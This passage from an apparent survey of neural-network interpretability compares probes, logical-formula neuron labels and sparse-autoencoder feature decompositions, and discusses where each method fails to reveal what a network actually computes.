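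Olah uses the local code to point out a problem with linear probes. A probe for "red" will succeed completely if it gives a weight of 1 to each of the four neurons for red shapes and 0 to the rest. But Olah doesn't think this code should count as having a red feature, because the network stores red circles, red squares and so on separately, and only the researcher's probe adds them together.

Deleting a probe's direction can leave most of a later unit's activation intact. For a red circle, the four neurons for red shapes have activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (½, ½, ½, ½). The reading along that direction is ½, so removing it subtracts ½ × (½, ½, ½, ½) and leaves (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). A later unit that copies the red-circle neuron falls only from 1 to 0.75. Similarly, deleting a probe's "blue" direction from a local code would leave unit B at 0.75, whereas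 deleting b takes unit A to 0. *Representation biases* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation. Researchers must be able to decode the information from it, and changing it must also change the system's behaviour in the expected way.

### Combining features or recalling them

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) draws a similar contrast between feature combination and feature recall. In feature combination, a network detects one feature from many others, as when an image network detects a circle from curved edges. In feature recall, one active feature retrieves others stored in the network's weights. In Beckmann's idealised example, a language model completes "Michael Jordan plays". An MLP layer first combines a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature into "Michael Jordan", then recalls "plays basketball" from the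 combined feature. Nothing in the words "Michael" and "Jordan" is about basketball, so it would be odd to say that the layer detected basketball in the input.

The trouble is that both operations use the same mathematics. A layer multiplies its input vector by a table of weights. One can work out each output separately, as a weighted sum of all the inputs, which looks like combination. Or one can take each input in turn, scale its row of weights, and add up the rows, which looks like recall. The numbers come out the same. Beckmann accepts that the distinction may therefore be no more than a useful way of reading the network, but suggests a measurement that might make it more than that. The connectivity ratio of an output feature is

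CR = max |wᵢ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights from the input features. A value near 1 means that one input does nearly all the work, which suggests recall. A low value suggests combination.

Unit A has two weights of 1, so its ratio is 0.5. Units B and C each have a single weight of 1, so their ratio is 1. The ratio correctly separates A from B, but it groups B with C, even though B passes on a stored pair and C passes on a colour. It also describes only one step, so B scores as pure recall even if p combined hundreds of pixels to detect the blue square.

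The ratio also depends on the scale of the features. If the network represented blue with a 2 instead of a 1, it could halve the weight and compute the same activations for A, but the ratio would rise to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the input's activation, which would bring the ratio for a blue square back to 0.5. Beckmann also warns that the ratio makes sense only between features, not raw neurons, so researchers would first have to separate the features with something like a transcoder, and any mistakes at that stage would affect the ratio. The paper proposes tests on trained models but reports none.

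### Do trained networks really differ like this?

Units A, B and C are invented, and premise 3 would matter much less if training always produced the same parts for the same function. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) provides a real parallel. It studied how language models answer two-step factual questions, such as the year in which the author of a given book was born. Sometimes the models computed the author first and then the year. At other times they went directly from the title to the year, with no readily detectable trace of the author, so a correct answer does not show which route a model took. The models tended to take the direct route when their word vectors already allowed a translation from the title to the year.

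*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison, between two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input on the grid. The researchers could also map each neuron's activation over the whole picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of mutated versions. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the skull using ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

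In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different neurons corresponded to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The conventionally trained copy had no such symmetry until its output layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Someone who saw only the skull might reasonably guess that the network computes one side and reuses it for the other, which is roughly true of the Picbreeder network but false of the copy.

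Kumar and colleagues judged the neurons largely by eye, and these are toy networks. The two skulls match on a grid of pixels, so they might still differ between those pixels. Even so, the result is good evidence for premise 3. It concerns the output of a whole network, but it also applies to features, because a feature's activation is the output of the part of the network that comes before it.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, investigated when training produces the more organised kind of network. They trained networks on the Picbreeder images, removed one neuron from each pair with very similar activation maps, and trained again. In one case this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. Other standard methods of removing a similar number of weights did not have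 this effect. The result also depended on the number of layers. For the skull image, the organised structure appeared with twelve layers but disappeared with eleven or thirteen.

The skull experiments also suggest, but don't quite establish, that the same target can lead to different parts. Networks with different outputs can be expected to differ inside, and Do and colleagues do not show that networks of different depths drew the skull equally well. They also found that the training method that fitted the image more closely produced the more organised network.

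Their measure of compositionality is also questionable. They changed one weight at a time, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same thing, and counted the share of weights that passed. This measures how robust the picture is to changes in single weights. A weight that hardly affected anything would pass, whether or not the network was built from reusable parts. The prompt in their appendix instead has the model judge whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so it is unclear how they counted a "yes".

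A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on premise 3. The input was three on-off numbers, and the target was the sum of whichever of three striped patterns they switched on. Every network trained on all eight possible inputs. Do and colleagues called a network compositional if the neurons in its first hidden layer each mostly tracked one of the three numbers. Only some random starting points led to compositional networks. The share that did was highest with six neurons per layer and roughly two to four layers, and it fell as the layers became wider.

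So networks trained on every possible input for the same target can still end up with different parts. The result is preliminary, based on ten runs per network size and shown in a figure labeled as a placeholder. The researchers also kept any network with an error below 0.05, so the outputs were close but not necessarily identical.

Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They argue that, among all the settings of the weights that fit the target, the compositional share is at most

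W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

for P patterns, W neurons per layer and L layers. With three patterns, six neurons and two layers this comes to 120/216, or about 0.56. Their own table gives 0.0026 for the same case, while the text predicts a share close to 1. An upper limit of 0.56 rules that prediction out, so for now the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### Would enough inputs settle the function?

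One objection to premise 2 is that different functions must give different values somewhere, so a large and varied enough collection will distinguish them. This is true of unit C, where one blue circle is enough to reveal the difference. If b and s could only be 0 or 1, and nothing else affected the unit, the four pictures in the table would fully determine its function.

With continuous values, even infinitely many examples from one interval may not show which function produced them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of y = |x|, which is identical to a repeating triangle wave for every x between −1 and 1. At x = 1.5, however, |x| is 1.5 and the wave is 0.5.

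Researchers usually know something about the computation in advance, though. Suppose the researcher knows that the unit computes ReLU(ub + vs + c) for some numbers u, v and c. The four pictures still leave several possibilities. For example, ReLU(2b + 2s − 3) also fits the values for A in the table, but it gives 0.6 at b = s = 0.9, where A gives 0.8. Three well-chosen measurements are enough to determine u, v and c. If the unit gives 1 at (b, s) = (1, 1), 1 at (2, 0) and 2 at (2, 1), then u and v must be 1 and c must be −1.

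The objection therefore succeeds when a researcher knows what kind of function to expect. But in this case she also had to know that b and s are the unit's only inputs, and be able to measure them. She could not have learned these facts about the unit's parts from a sorted list of pictures. Even with the complete function, she could not tell A from a version of B that gave the same output for every input.

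### Does anything but the function matter?

One objection to premise 4 is that if two features fire on exactly the same inputs, it makes no practical difference how the network computes them. This is correct for some purposes. Someone who only wants to predict a feature's activation in an unmodified network needs only the function from inputs to activations. That function is enough to answer what-if questions about new inputs, including inputs from a different source. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if it isn't the only valid one.

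Control, however, usually involves changing the network, such as by deleting b or training further, and then the parts can matter a great deal. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull study, compared networks that began with nearly the same outputs. In the simplest case, the target was y = |x|. They built one network by hand using the fact that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and trained others on points from the curve. They then continued to train every network, but only on inputs of zero or more, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it back again, twenty times. After each round, they checked how the outputs for negative inputs had changed.

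The hand-built network preserved the negative half much better than the conventionally trained networks did. It joins the two halves early and passes the result through shared weights, so one change to a shared weight can alter the slope on both sides and a later change can restore it. The conventionally trained networks lacked this structure, and training one side steadily damaged the other. The skull networks behaved similarly. After thirty rounds of training on the area around the mouth to make it open and close, the rest of the face remained coherent in the Picbreeder network but deteriorated in the conventionally trained one.

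The advantage depended on the new training target. When Lehman and Stanley replaced the change of slope with a sawtooth wave, the hand-built network did no better than the others. When they trained the skull networks to paint an X on one side of the face, all of them degraded badly. Even the hand-built network forgot some of what it had learned when the slope changed in one jump. The parts therefore affected which changes a network could absorb, and nobody could have predicted this from the original curve or picture.

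### Can contrasts reveal the parts?

A contrast set consists of inputs that differ in one chosen respect, such as a blue square and an otherwise identical red one. Psychologists learn about mental processes from people's answers to carefully chosen questions, and perhaps interpretability researchers can use contrast sets to learn about features in the same way. On this objection, premise 3 is true, but the parts don't stay hidden, because they often leave traces in the function.

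Activations can sometimes distinguish the two units. So far each picture has contained one shape. Suppose the researcher now shows the network a blue circle beside a red square, and b responds to blue and s to squares anywhere in the picture. Both are 1, so unit A fires although there is no blue square. Unit B stays at 0 if p responds only to an actual blue square. We would expect A's mistake from a unit that combines separate detectors for colour and shape, so the researcher has good reason to look for them.

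Most contrasts are less informative. Repainting a blue square red takes both A and B from 1 to 0, so it does not distinguish them. The picture with two shapes distinguished A from B because they are different functions when a picture can contain more than one shape. If p had private detectors and made the same mistake as A, no picture could distinguish p from A. Contrast sets can suggest which parts to look for and rule out some possibilities, but a researcher still has to check inside the network.

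Examining a network's internals does not always identify a single computation either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. Some of this variety may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes differences between circuits in language models to redundant routes through the model, where small differences in the inputs can determine which route a search keeps. But the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that two circuits for the same behaviour are versions of one mechanism.

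## Describing a neuron by a logical formula of concepts

"Blue AND square" describes units A and B equally well, although only A combines a blue feature with a square feature. Such a formula can still be more useful than a sorted list of examples, because a program can search for it automatically and score it on every image in a collection, including those that don't activate the neuron. The program can also find exclusions, such as "AND NOT sign", that a person looking only at the top examples would probably miss.

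### Matching a neuron to one concept

The method started with single concepts. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images whose pixels carry labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat".

The neurons here are channels, so each has a grid of activations for every image. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the value that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They enlarged the grids to the size of the images, marked the locations above that value, and compared the marked locations with the region for each concept:

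IoU = locations in both regions ÷ locations in at least one of them

The concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU) became the neuron's label, and the neuron counted as a detector for that concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

IoU penalises labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pets, tested on six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" are true of every picture that activates the neuron, so a score that checks only those pictures can't distinguish the two labels. A score that checks only for false positives can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", because neither is true of any picture that doesn't activate the neuron. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

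Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether labels for neurons in a scene-recognition network described the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly. They used only neurons whose pattern people had already agreed on. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures to label those neurons well.

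The researchers also replaced the 256 neurons of the fifth layer with 256 randomly rotated directions, which carry exactly the same information. The number of different concepts matched fell by 80%. This is compatible with the BERT study, where people found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, because Bau's test is much harder to pass. A direction must match a concept from a fixed list across the whole collection, rather than just have ten top examples with something in common.

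### Adding AND, OR and NOT

A neuron that responds to both lakes and rivers will match "water" only partly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore describes neurons with logical combinations of concepts. OR joins the image regions of two concepts, AND keeps only their overlap, and NOT takes everything outside a concept's region.

Trying every combination is rarely practical. With 1,198 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. They scored all the single concepts and kept the ten best. They then attached every concept to each of those ten, scored the results and kept the ten best again, repeating this step until the formulas reached a maximum length.

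Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations. The search might go as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Formula | Locations covered | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 150 | 60 | 60/190 = 0.32 |
| water OR river | 200 | 85 | 85/215 = 0.40 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 130 | 75 | 75/155 = 0.48 |

The denominator of each fraction is the 100 locations where the neuron fires plus the locations the formula covers, minus those in both groups, which would otherwise be counted twice. In this example "river" doesn't overlap with "water", so it adds 50 new locations, and the neuron fires at 25 of them. "AND NOT blue" then removes 70 locations. The neuron fires at 10 of these, but removing them all is still worthwhile because it doesn't fire at the other 60.

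Despite the "AND NOT blue" in the formula, the neuron fires on some blue water, at 10 of the 70 blue locations. The final formula also misses 25 of the places where the neuron fires and includes 55 where it does not.

### What the formulas contained

Mu and Andreas explained all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. One neuron that Network Dissection would label "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports ground but not to football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with a formula.

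Some of this improvement was inevitable because, as with weighted sums, adding concepts nearly always improves the fit to the images used for the search. Scoring the formulas on other images would show how much of the improvement holds beyond those images.

The formulas also fit loosely. If a neuron and its formula each cover 100 locations, an IoU of 0.059 means that they share about 11 of them, and 0.099 means about 18. This is far better than chance, since two random regions that each cover only 0.5% of the collection would hardly overlap. But the formula leaves most of the neuron's firing unexplained, even where it fires most strongly.

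The researchers inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons by eye. They judged that 40 (31%) were polysemantic and that the other 88 each responded to a meaningful combination. Fifty of these 88 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 had a common visual pattern but unrelated words, and 10 had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that".

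They also studied a language model trained on natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The available concepts were whether a given common word or part of speech appeared in either sentence, and how many words the two sentences shared. Many neurons responded to crude cues. One fired when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Such cues often work on the training data, but using them doesn't require understanding the sentences.

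For each neuron, Mu and Andreas compared the IoU with the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated the neuron. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31), while in the language model it tended to be lower (−0.60). The choice of concepts most likely explains the reversal. Recognising a kitchen by its stove is reasonable, but a neuron that closely matches a formula about single words is almost certainly relying on a shortcut. A high IoU shows only that a neuron matches the available concepts, which may or may not be good ones for the task.

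### Covering more of the activation range

The top 0.5% of activations may not be typical of the rest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) grouped each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. The formulas' average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest.

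The lowest activations are not necessarily the easiest to explain. Their formulas were usually lists of colours and other very common concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas appeared for many neurons. An untrained network produced formulas of this kind in every range. The researchers concluded that the search returns them when there is nothing to find, which happened in 93% of the lowest ranges and in none of the highest.

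A high IoU is easier to achieve when a neuron's activations fall in the chosen range at many locations. A formula that covers every location will have an IoU of 0.30 if the activations fall in that range at a random 30% of locations, but only 0.005 if they do so at 0.5%. An IoU of 0.09 for the highest activation range can therefore be much stronger evidence than 0.27 for the lowest.

Between these extremes, the formulas often became more specific as the activation rose. One neuron responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly narrow contexts. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. A description based only on the top range would have made this neuron seem simpler than it is.

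### Searching every formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards most candidates early. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, search all formulas up to a fixed length without scoring each one. For a partial formula such as "table OR sink", their algorithm calculates the highest IoU that any extension of it could reach. If another formula is certain to score higher, the algorithm can safely discard the partial formula and all its extensions.

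In a comparison with the optimal search on formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161 when the labelled regions overlapped. The losses were small, however. Where the two methods disagreed in ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. Poor searching is therefore not the main reason the formulas fit so loosely.

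Formulas with similar scores can still differ considerably in meaning. For one neuron, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white" (IoU 0.036), which requires the sink to be white. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" (IoU 0.040), which accepts a sink of any colour.

### Adding concepts without drawing outlines

Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, so there have been few suitable collections. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human labels with a segmentation model, which outlines whatever concepts the user names. On a standard collection of scenes, the resulting formulas had about the same IoU as formulas based on human labels, and slightly higher IoU in the top range (0.079 against 0.070).

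The advantage was clearer for a network that identifies bird species. Without outlines for suitable bird concepts, a researcher would have to use a collection of ordinary scenes, which gave some bird neurons labels such as "pool table". Using bird concepts and the segmentation model raised the average IoU in the top range from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the relevance of the formulas rose from 1.51 to 4.30 on a five-point scale.

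For the scene network, however, the formulas based on human labels and those based on the segmentation model shared only 56% of their concepts in the top range. Some differences were trivial, as when "CD player" became "video player". Others came from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The formulas also depended on the list of concepts. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, so the search returned "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the formula changed and its IoU rose.

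*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which doesn't use outlines of concepts. It requires only labels showing whether a concept is present somewhere in an image. INVERT reduces the neuron's activations on each image to one number, usually the average, and estimates the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. This probability, known as the AUC, is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a match no better than chance. INVERT searches for the logical formula with the highest AUC and tests whether the result could be a coincidence.

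Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose classes are known. It identified the correct class for 73.2% of the output neurons in an image classifier, compared with 19.2% for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangles around the objects instead of their outlines.

INVERT also has a weakness, because AUC hardly penalises a label that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires strongly for exactly 100 blue squares in a collection of 50,000 images, and a label covers only 50 of them. The other 50 count as images without the concept, but they are so few that the AUC stays above 0.99, whereas the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring methods penalise labels that are too narrow or too broad, and found that IoU passed but AUC failed. Bykov and colleagues had noticed that a single narrow class usually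 got the highest AUC, and proposed requiring a formula to cover a minimum share of the images.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies structured descriptions to the SAE features of language models. Its notation can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, and can combine these in sequences, alternatives and contexts. For example, a pattern can describe a political title followed by a last name. The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones, and their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for one common English-language method and 55 for another. A language model writes each pattern from the feature's top ten activating examples, without a search for the best overlap, so the result is an example-based explanation in a stricter notation.

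### Does the network compute the AND?

Formulas from an IoU search share the main limit of activating examples, because the search uses the neuron's activations and the labels but not the network's weights. A formula's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together, but this is not direct evidence that the network has corresponding parts or combines them in the same way.

The search could give the same formula to two neurons that work differently. Mu and Andreas describe one real neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An earlier "blue" feature might suppress this neuron, as in ReLU(water − blue). Or the neuron might respond to the greens and browns of murky water without using a "blue" feature, so it wouldn't fire on a clear blue lake. In both cases, the neuron would fire on much the same photographs.

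A researcher could distinguish them by deleting the "blue" feature, as with units A and B. The researcher can use the formula to choose this experiment but not to predict its result. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

Bykov and colleagues built logical combinations of neurons. To detect boathouses, they took three neurons that INVERT had matched to "boat", "house" and "lakeside" and rescaled their activations to lie between 0 and 1. They then used the smallest of the three as a logical AND, since it is high only if all three are high. This detected boathouses better than any of the three neurons did alone. The experiment shows that the labels were good enough to be useful, but the AND was computed by the researchers rather than by the network.

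### Predicting new mistakes

A defender of formulas could reply that they predict how a neuron will respond to new inputs as well as summarising old examples. Ten photographs of green lakes might suggest "lake", "landscape" or "green", and they don't show whether the neuron would respond to a blue lake. The formula "water AND NOT blue" predicts that it would not, and someone can test that prediction.

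Mu and Andreas ran tests of this kind by editing inputs to make what they called "copy-paste" adversarial examples. They chose neurons in the last hidden layer, where each neuron has a direct weight to every possible answer. They used the formula to work out how to change a neuron's activation, and the weight to predict which answer would gain or lose support.

- A neuron for non-blue water supported the answer "swimming hole". When the researchers made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto".
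- A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".
- In the language model, the "nobody" neuron supported "contradiction". The premise was that three women were preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the original hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking". When the researchers changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction". The correct answer was that the premise neither implied nor contradicted it.

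These are predictions about untested inputs, and the reply succeeds to that extent. A list of top examples might have included an igloo, but it would not have shown that blue water was an exception. But Mu and Andreas report individual successes and no success rate, and the edits didn't always work. If the pasted object was too small, the network usually kept its original answer.

The successes also don't show what the neurons compute. ReLU(water − blue) and the murky-water neuron would both stop firing when the water turns blue, so the "grotto" result does not distinguish them. It also doesn't establish that this neuron caused the change, because turning the water blue made many other networks, whose neurons nobody had examined, answer "grotto" too. Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the training data that all the networks had learned. The igloo worked only on the original network,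 so that mistake is more specific to it, but pasting in an igloo presumably changes the activations of many neurons. A better test would be to paste in the igloo while holding the suspected neuron at its old value, and see whether the answer returns to "corridor".

Some predictions have even less support, because the collection contains no relevant case. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This formula seems to predict that the neuron would ignore a ball pit in a dining room, but the collection contained no such scene, so the prediction was never tested. Their optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and makes the opposite prediction.

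### One concept or several?

Most of the formulas that beam search finds rely on OR, as La Rosa and colleagues observed. The arithmetic of IoU favours it. Adding a new concept with OR improves the score whenever

newly shared locations ÷ newly added mistakes > current IoU

If the current IoU is 0.06, adding a concept with OR raises it as long as the concept brings more than 6 new matches for every 100 new mistakes, so the neuron can be inactive at about 94% of the new locations. A long list of concepts joined by OR may therefore include several that only occasionally activate the neuron.

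Such a list can also be an indirect description of a single concept. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", which looks like three unrelated roles. After examining the images, they concluded that the neuron detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. In a similar case from Bykov and colleagues, INVERT first matched a neuron to the single label "African chameleon". After they added images with Chinese watermarks to the collection, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

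A formula alone can't show whether an OR stands for one unnamed pattern or several separate ones, and a weighted sum of concepts such as "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled" has the same problem. Published counts of polysemantic neurons depend on human judgement and on how much of each neuron's activation range people consider. Mu and Andreas classified 31% of their sample as polysemantic using only the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues reported about 85%, but they counted a neuron if the formulas for any of its five ranges were unrelated, which is a much easier condition to meet.

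New inputs can help decide particular cases. If the neuron detects vertical rails, it should fire on iron railings in an empty field, with no cradle, bus or fire escape in the picture. If it doesn't, the three concepts are more likely to be separate. The igloo neuron seems to detect separate patterns, since igloos and clean rooms have little in common beyond being white. But it has only one weight to each answer, so an igloo and a laboratory that activate it equally give the same direct support to "clean room".

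## Splitting a feature's direction into simpler directions

A directional decomposition expresses a feature's vector, at least approximately, as a sum of vectors that come from the network's own activations. A logical formula instead uses concepts from a list that people wrote.

Researchers began to look for such parts partly because of a puzzle called feature splitting. When they train a larger SAE on the same layer, several narrower features often replace one feature of the smaller SAE. For instance, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text. A larger SAE had three instead, which fired on letters in base64, on digits in base64, and on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

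This has two main interpretations. The narrow features may be the real ones, and the network stores them in nearby directions that a small dictionary can cover only with a single average. Or the network may have simpler features, such as "digit" and "base64", and the larger dictionary has a separate entry for a common combination of them. The narrow features should have similar vectors in both cases, because they either lie close together or share a part, so their similarity doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

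Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether this helped the smaller one reconstruct activations more accurately. Many features did help, mostly those that pointed in a new direction. One such feature, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the next dictionary up, 657 had no close match in the smallest. A good deal of what a larger SAE adds is therefore new information rather than split features. Among the remaining features, some closely matched a single feature of the smaller SAE, while others closely matched several, as we would expect of combinations.

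### Why training can favour combinations

Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is the direction (0, 1), and a picture of a blue square gives the activation vector (0.9, 1.2). An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

0.9 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1)

1.5 × (0.6, 0.8)

The second way uses one "blue square" feature, whose vector has length 1 like the others. A penalty on the number of active features is twice as high for the first way. Many SAEs instead penalise the total strength of the active features, which is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 for the first way and 1.5 for the second. Both penalties favour the combined feature, even if colour and shape are completely independent in the pictures. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point about a "red triangle" feature and calls the problem feature composition.

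With three colours and three shapes, an SAE needs six dictionary features to represent the colours and shapes separately, but nine to represent every combination. A small dictionary may not have room for the extra three, which would explain why combinations appear as dictionaries grow.

A related effect, called absorption, occurs when one feature is active only if another is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through a case with two perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂. If we label w₁ "animal" and w₂ "dog" for illustration, a cat gives the activation vector w₁ and a dog gives w₁ + w₂. If a fraction p of the inputs show animals other than dogs and a fraction q show dogs, an SAE with separate features for w₁ and w₂ has p + 2q features active on average. If its "dog" feature instead writes w₁ + w₂ by itself, the average falls to p + q.

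The "animal" feature then does not activate on dogs. A researcher who looked at its activating examples would see cats, horses and birds, and might conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals, although w₁ is present in the activations for every dog. Similarly, a "deception" feature could fail to activate on cheating in exams because a combined feature activates instead.

Feature splitting is weak evidence about how the network is organised. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the training objective can favour a split dictionary even when the features behind the data have no finer levels. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so if a broad base64 feature disappears from a large dictionary, the network may still have one.

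### Decomposing the decoder vectors

If many features in a large SAE are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this by training an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of on activations. Its training set was the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 SAE. It learned to reconstruct each vector as a sum of meta-features from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four on average.

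The coloured shapes show how this can recover the parts. Put the three colours on the first three axes and the three shapes on the last three, and let each combination contain equal amounts of both:

blue square = 0.71 × (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

blue circle = 0.71 × (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

red square = 0.71 × (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

and so on for all nine. A meta-SAE with six entries cannot store nine vectors, but it can store the six axes and rebuild every vector from two of them. The "blue square" vector becomes 0.71 of "blue" plus 0.71 of "square". A meta-SAE with nine entries could simply copy the nine vectors and reveal nothing about their parts. The small size of the dictionary is thus essential to the method. In the GPT-2 experiment, an average meta-feature had to serve about 85 features (49,152 × 4 ÷ 2,304).

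The published decomposition of the "Einstein" feature has six parts: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Most of these fit what people know about Einstein. Electricity is less expected, since he is famous for relativity, but a dictionary of 2,304 entries may be too small to include rarer topics in physics. Spelling also appears in the decomposition of a "rugby" feature, whose parts include words starting with R and references to Ireland. The parts of an "Android" feature include mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

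GPT-4o-mini produced these names from activating examples. It described each SAE feature from text that activated it, then described each meta-feature from the SAE features that contained it. The decomposition itself provides only numbered vectors and their weights, so any mistake in reading the examples carries over to the names of the parts.

To test the names, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the parts are related to the feature, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong options were random features, so "German" and "scientists" only had to fit Einstein better than, say, a feature for commas. The test was also easier because the descriptions of the parts drew on the features that contained them, including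 the one GPT-4o-mini had to identify.

The parts also reconstruct the original vectors only partially. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. If that figure applied to a single vector, the sum of its parts would point about 42 degrees away from it. A list such as "German, scientist, famous" may therefore sound like a full description of Einstein but leave out much of the vector.

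Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail, and that no single size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether indivisible features exist.

### Are the parts more basic?

The parts a vector can be split into may be no closer to the units the network uses than the vector itself. One reason for doubt is that a meta-SAE's training set contains each feature's vector once, however often the feature fires. In an ordinary SAE's training, a feature that fires a million times in a body of text has far more influence than one that fires a hundred times. We should therefore expect a meta-SAE to represent rare concepts more precisely than an ordinary SAE of the same size, and common concepts less precisely.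 The parts it finds also depend on how the larger SAE happened to divide its entries among topics, since a topic split into a hundred features supplies a hundred training examples.

Researchers could correct for this by sampling decoder vectors in proportion to how strongly and often the features fire. The resulting meta-features would be closer to what a small ordinary SAE learns, but not obviously more basic. Meta-features are already quite similar to a small SAE's features. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's vector with the nearest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

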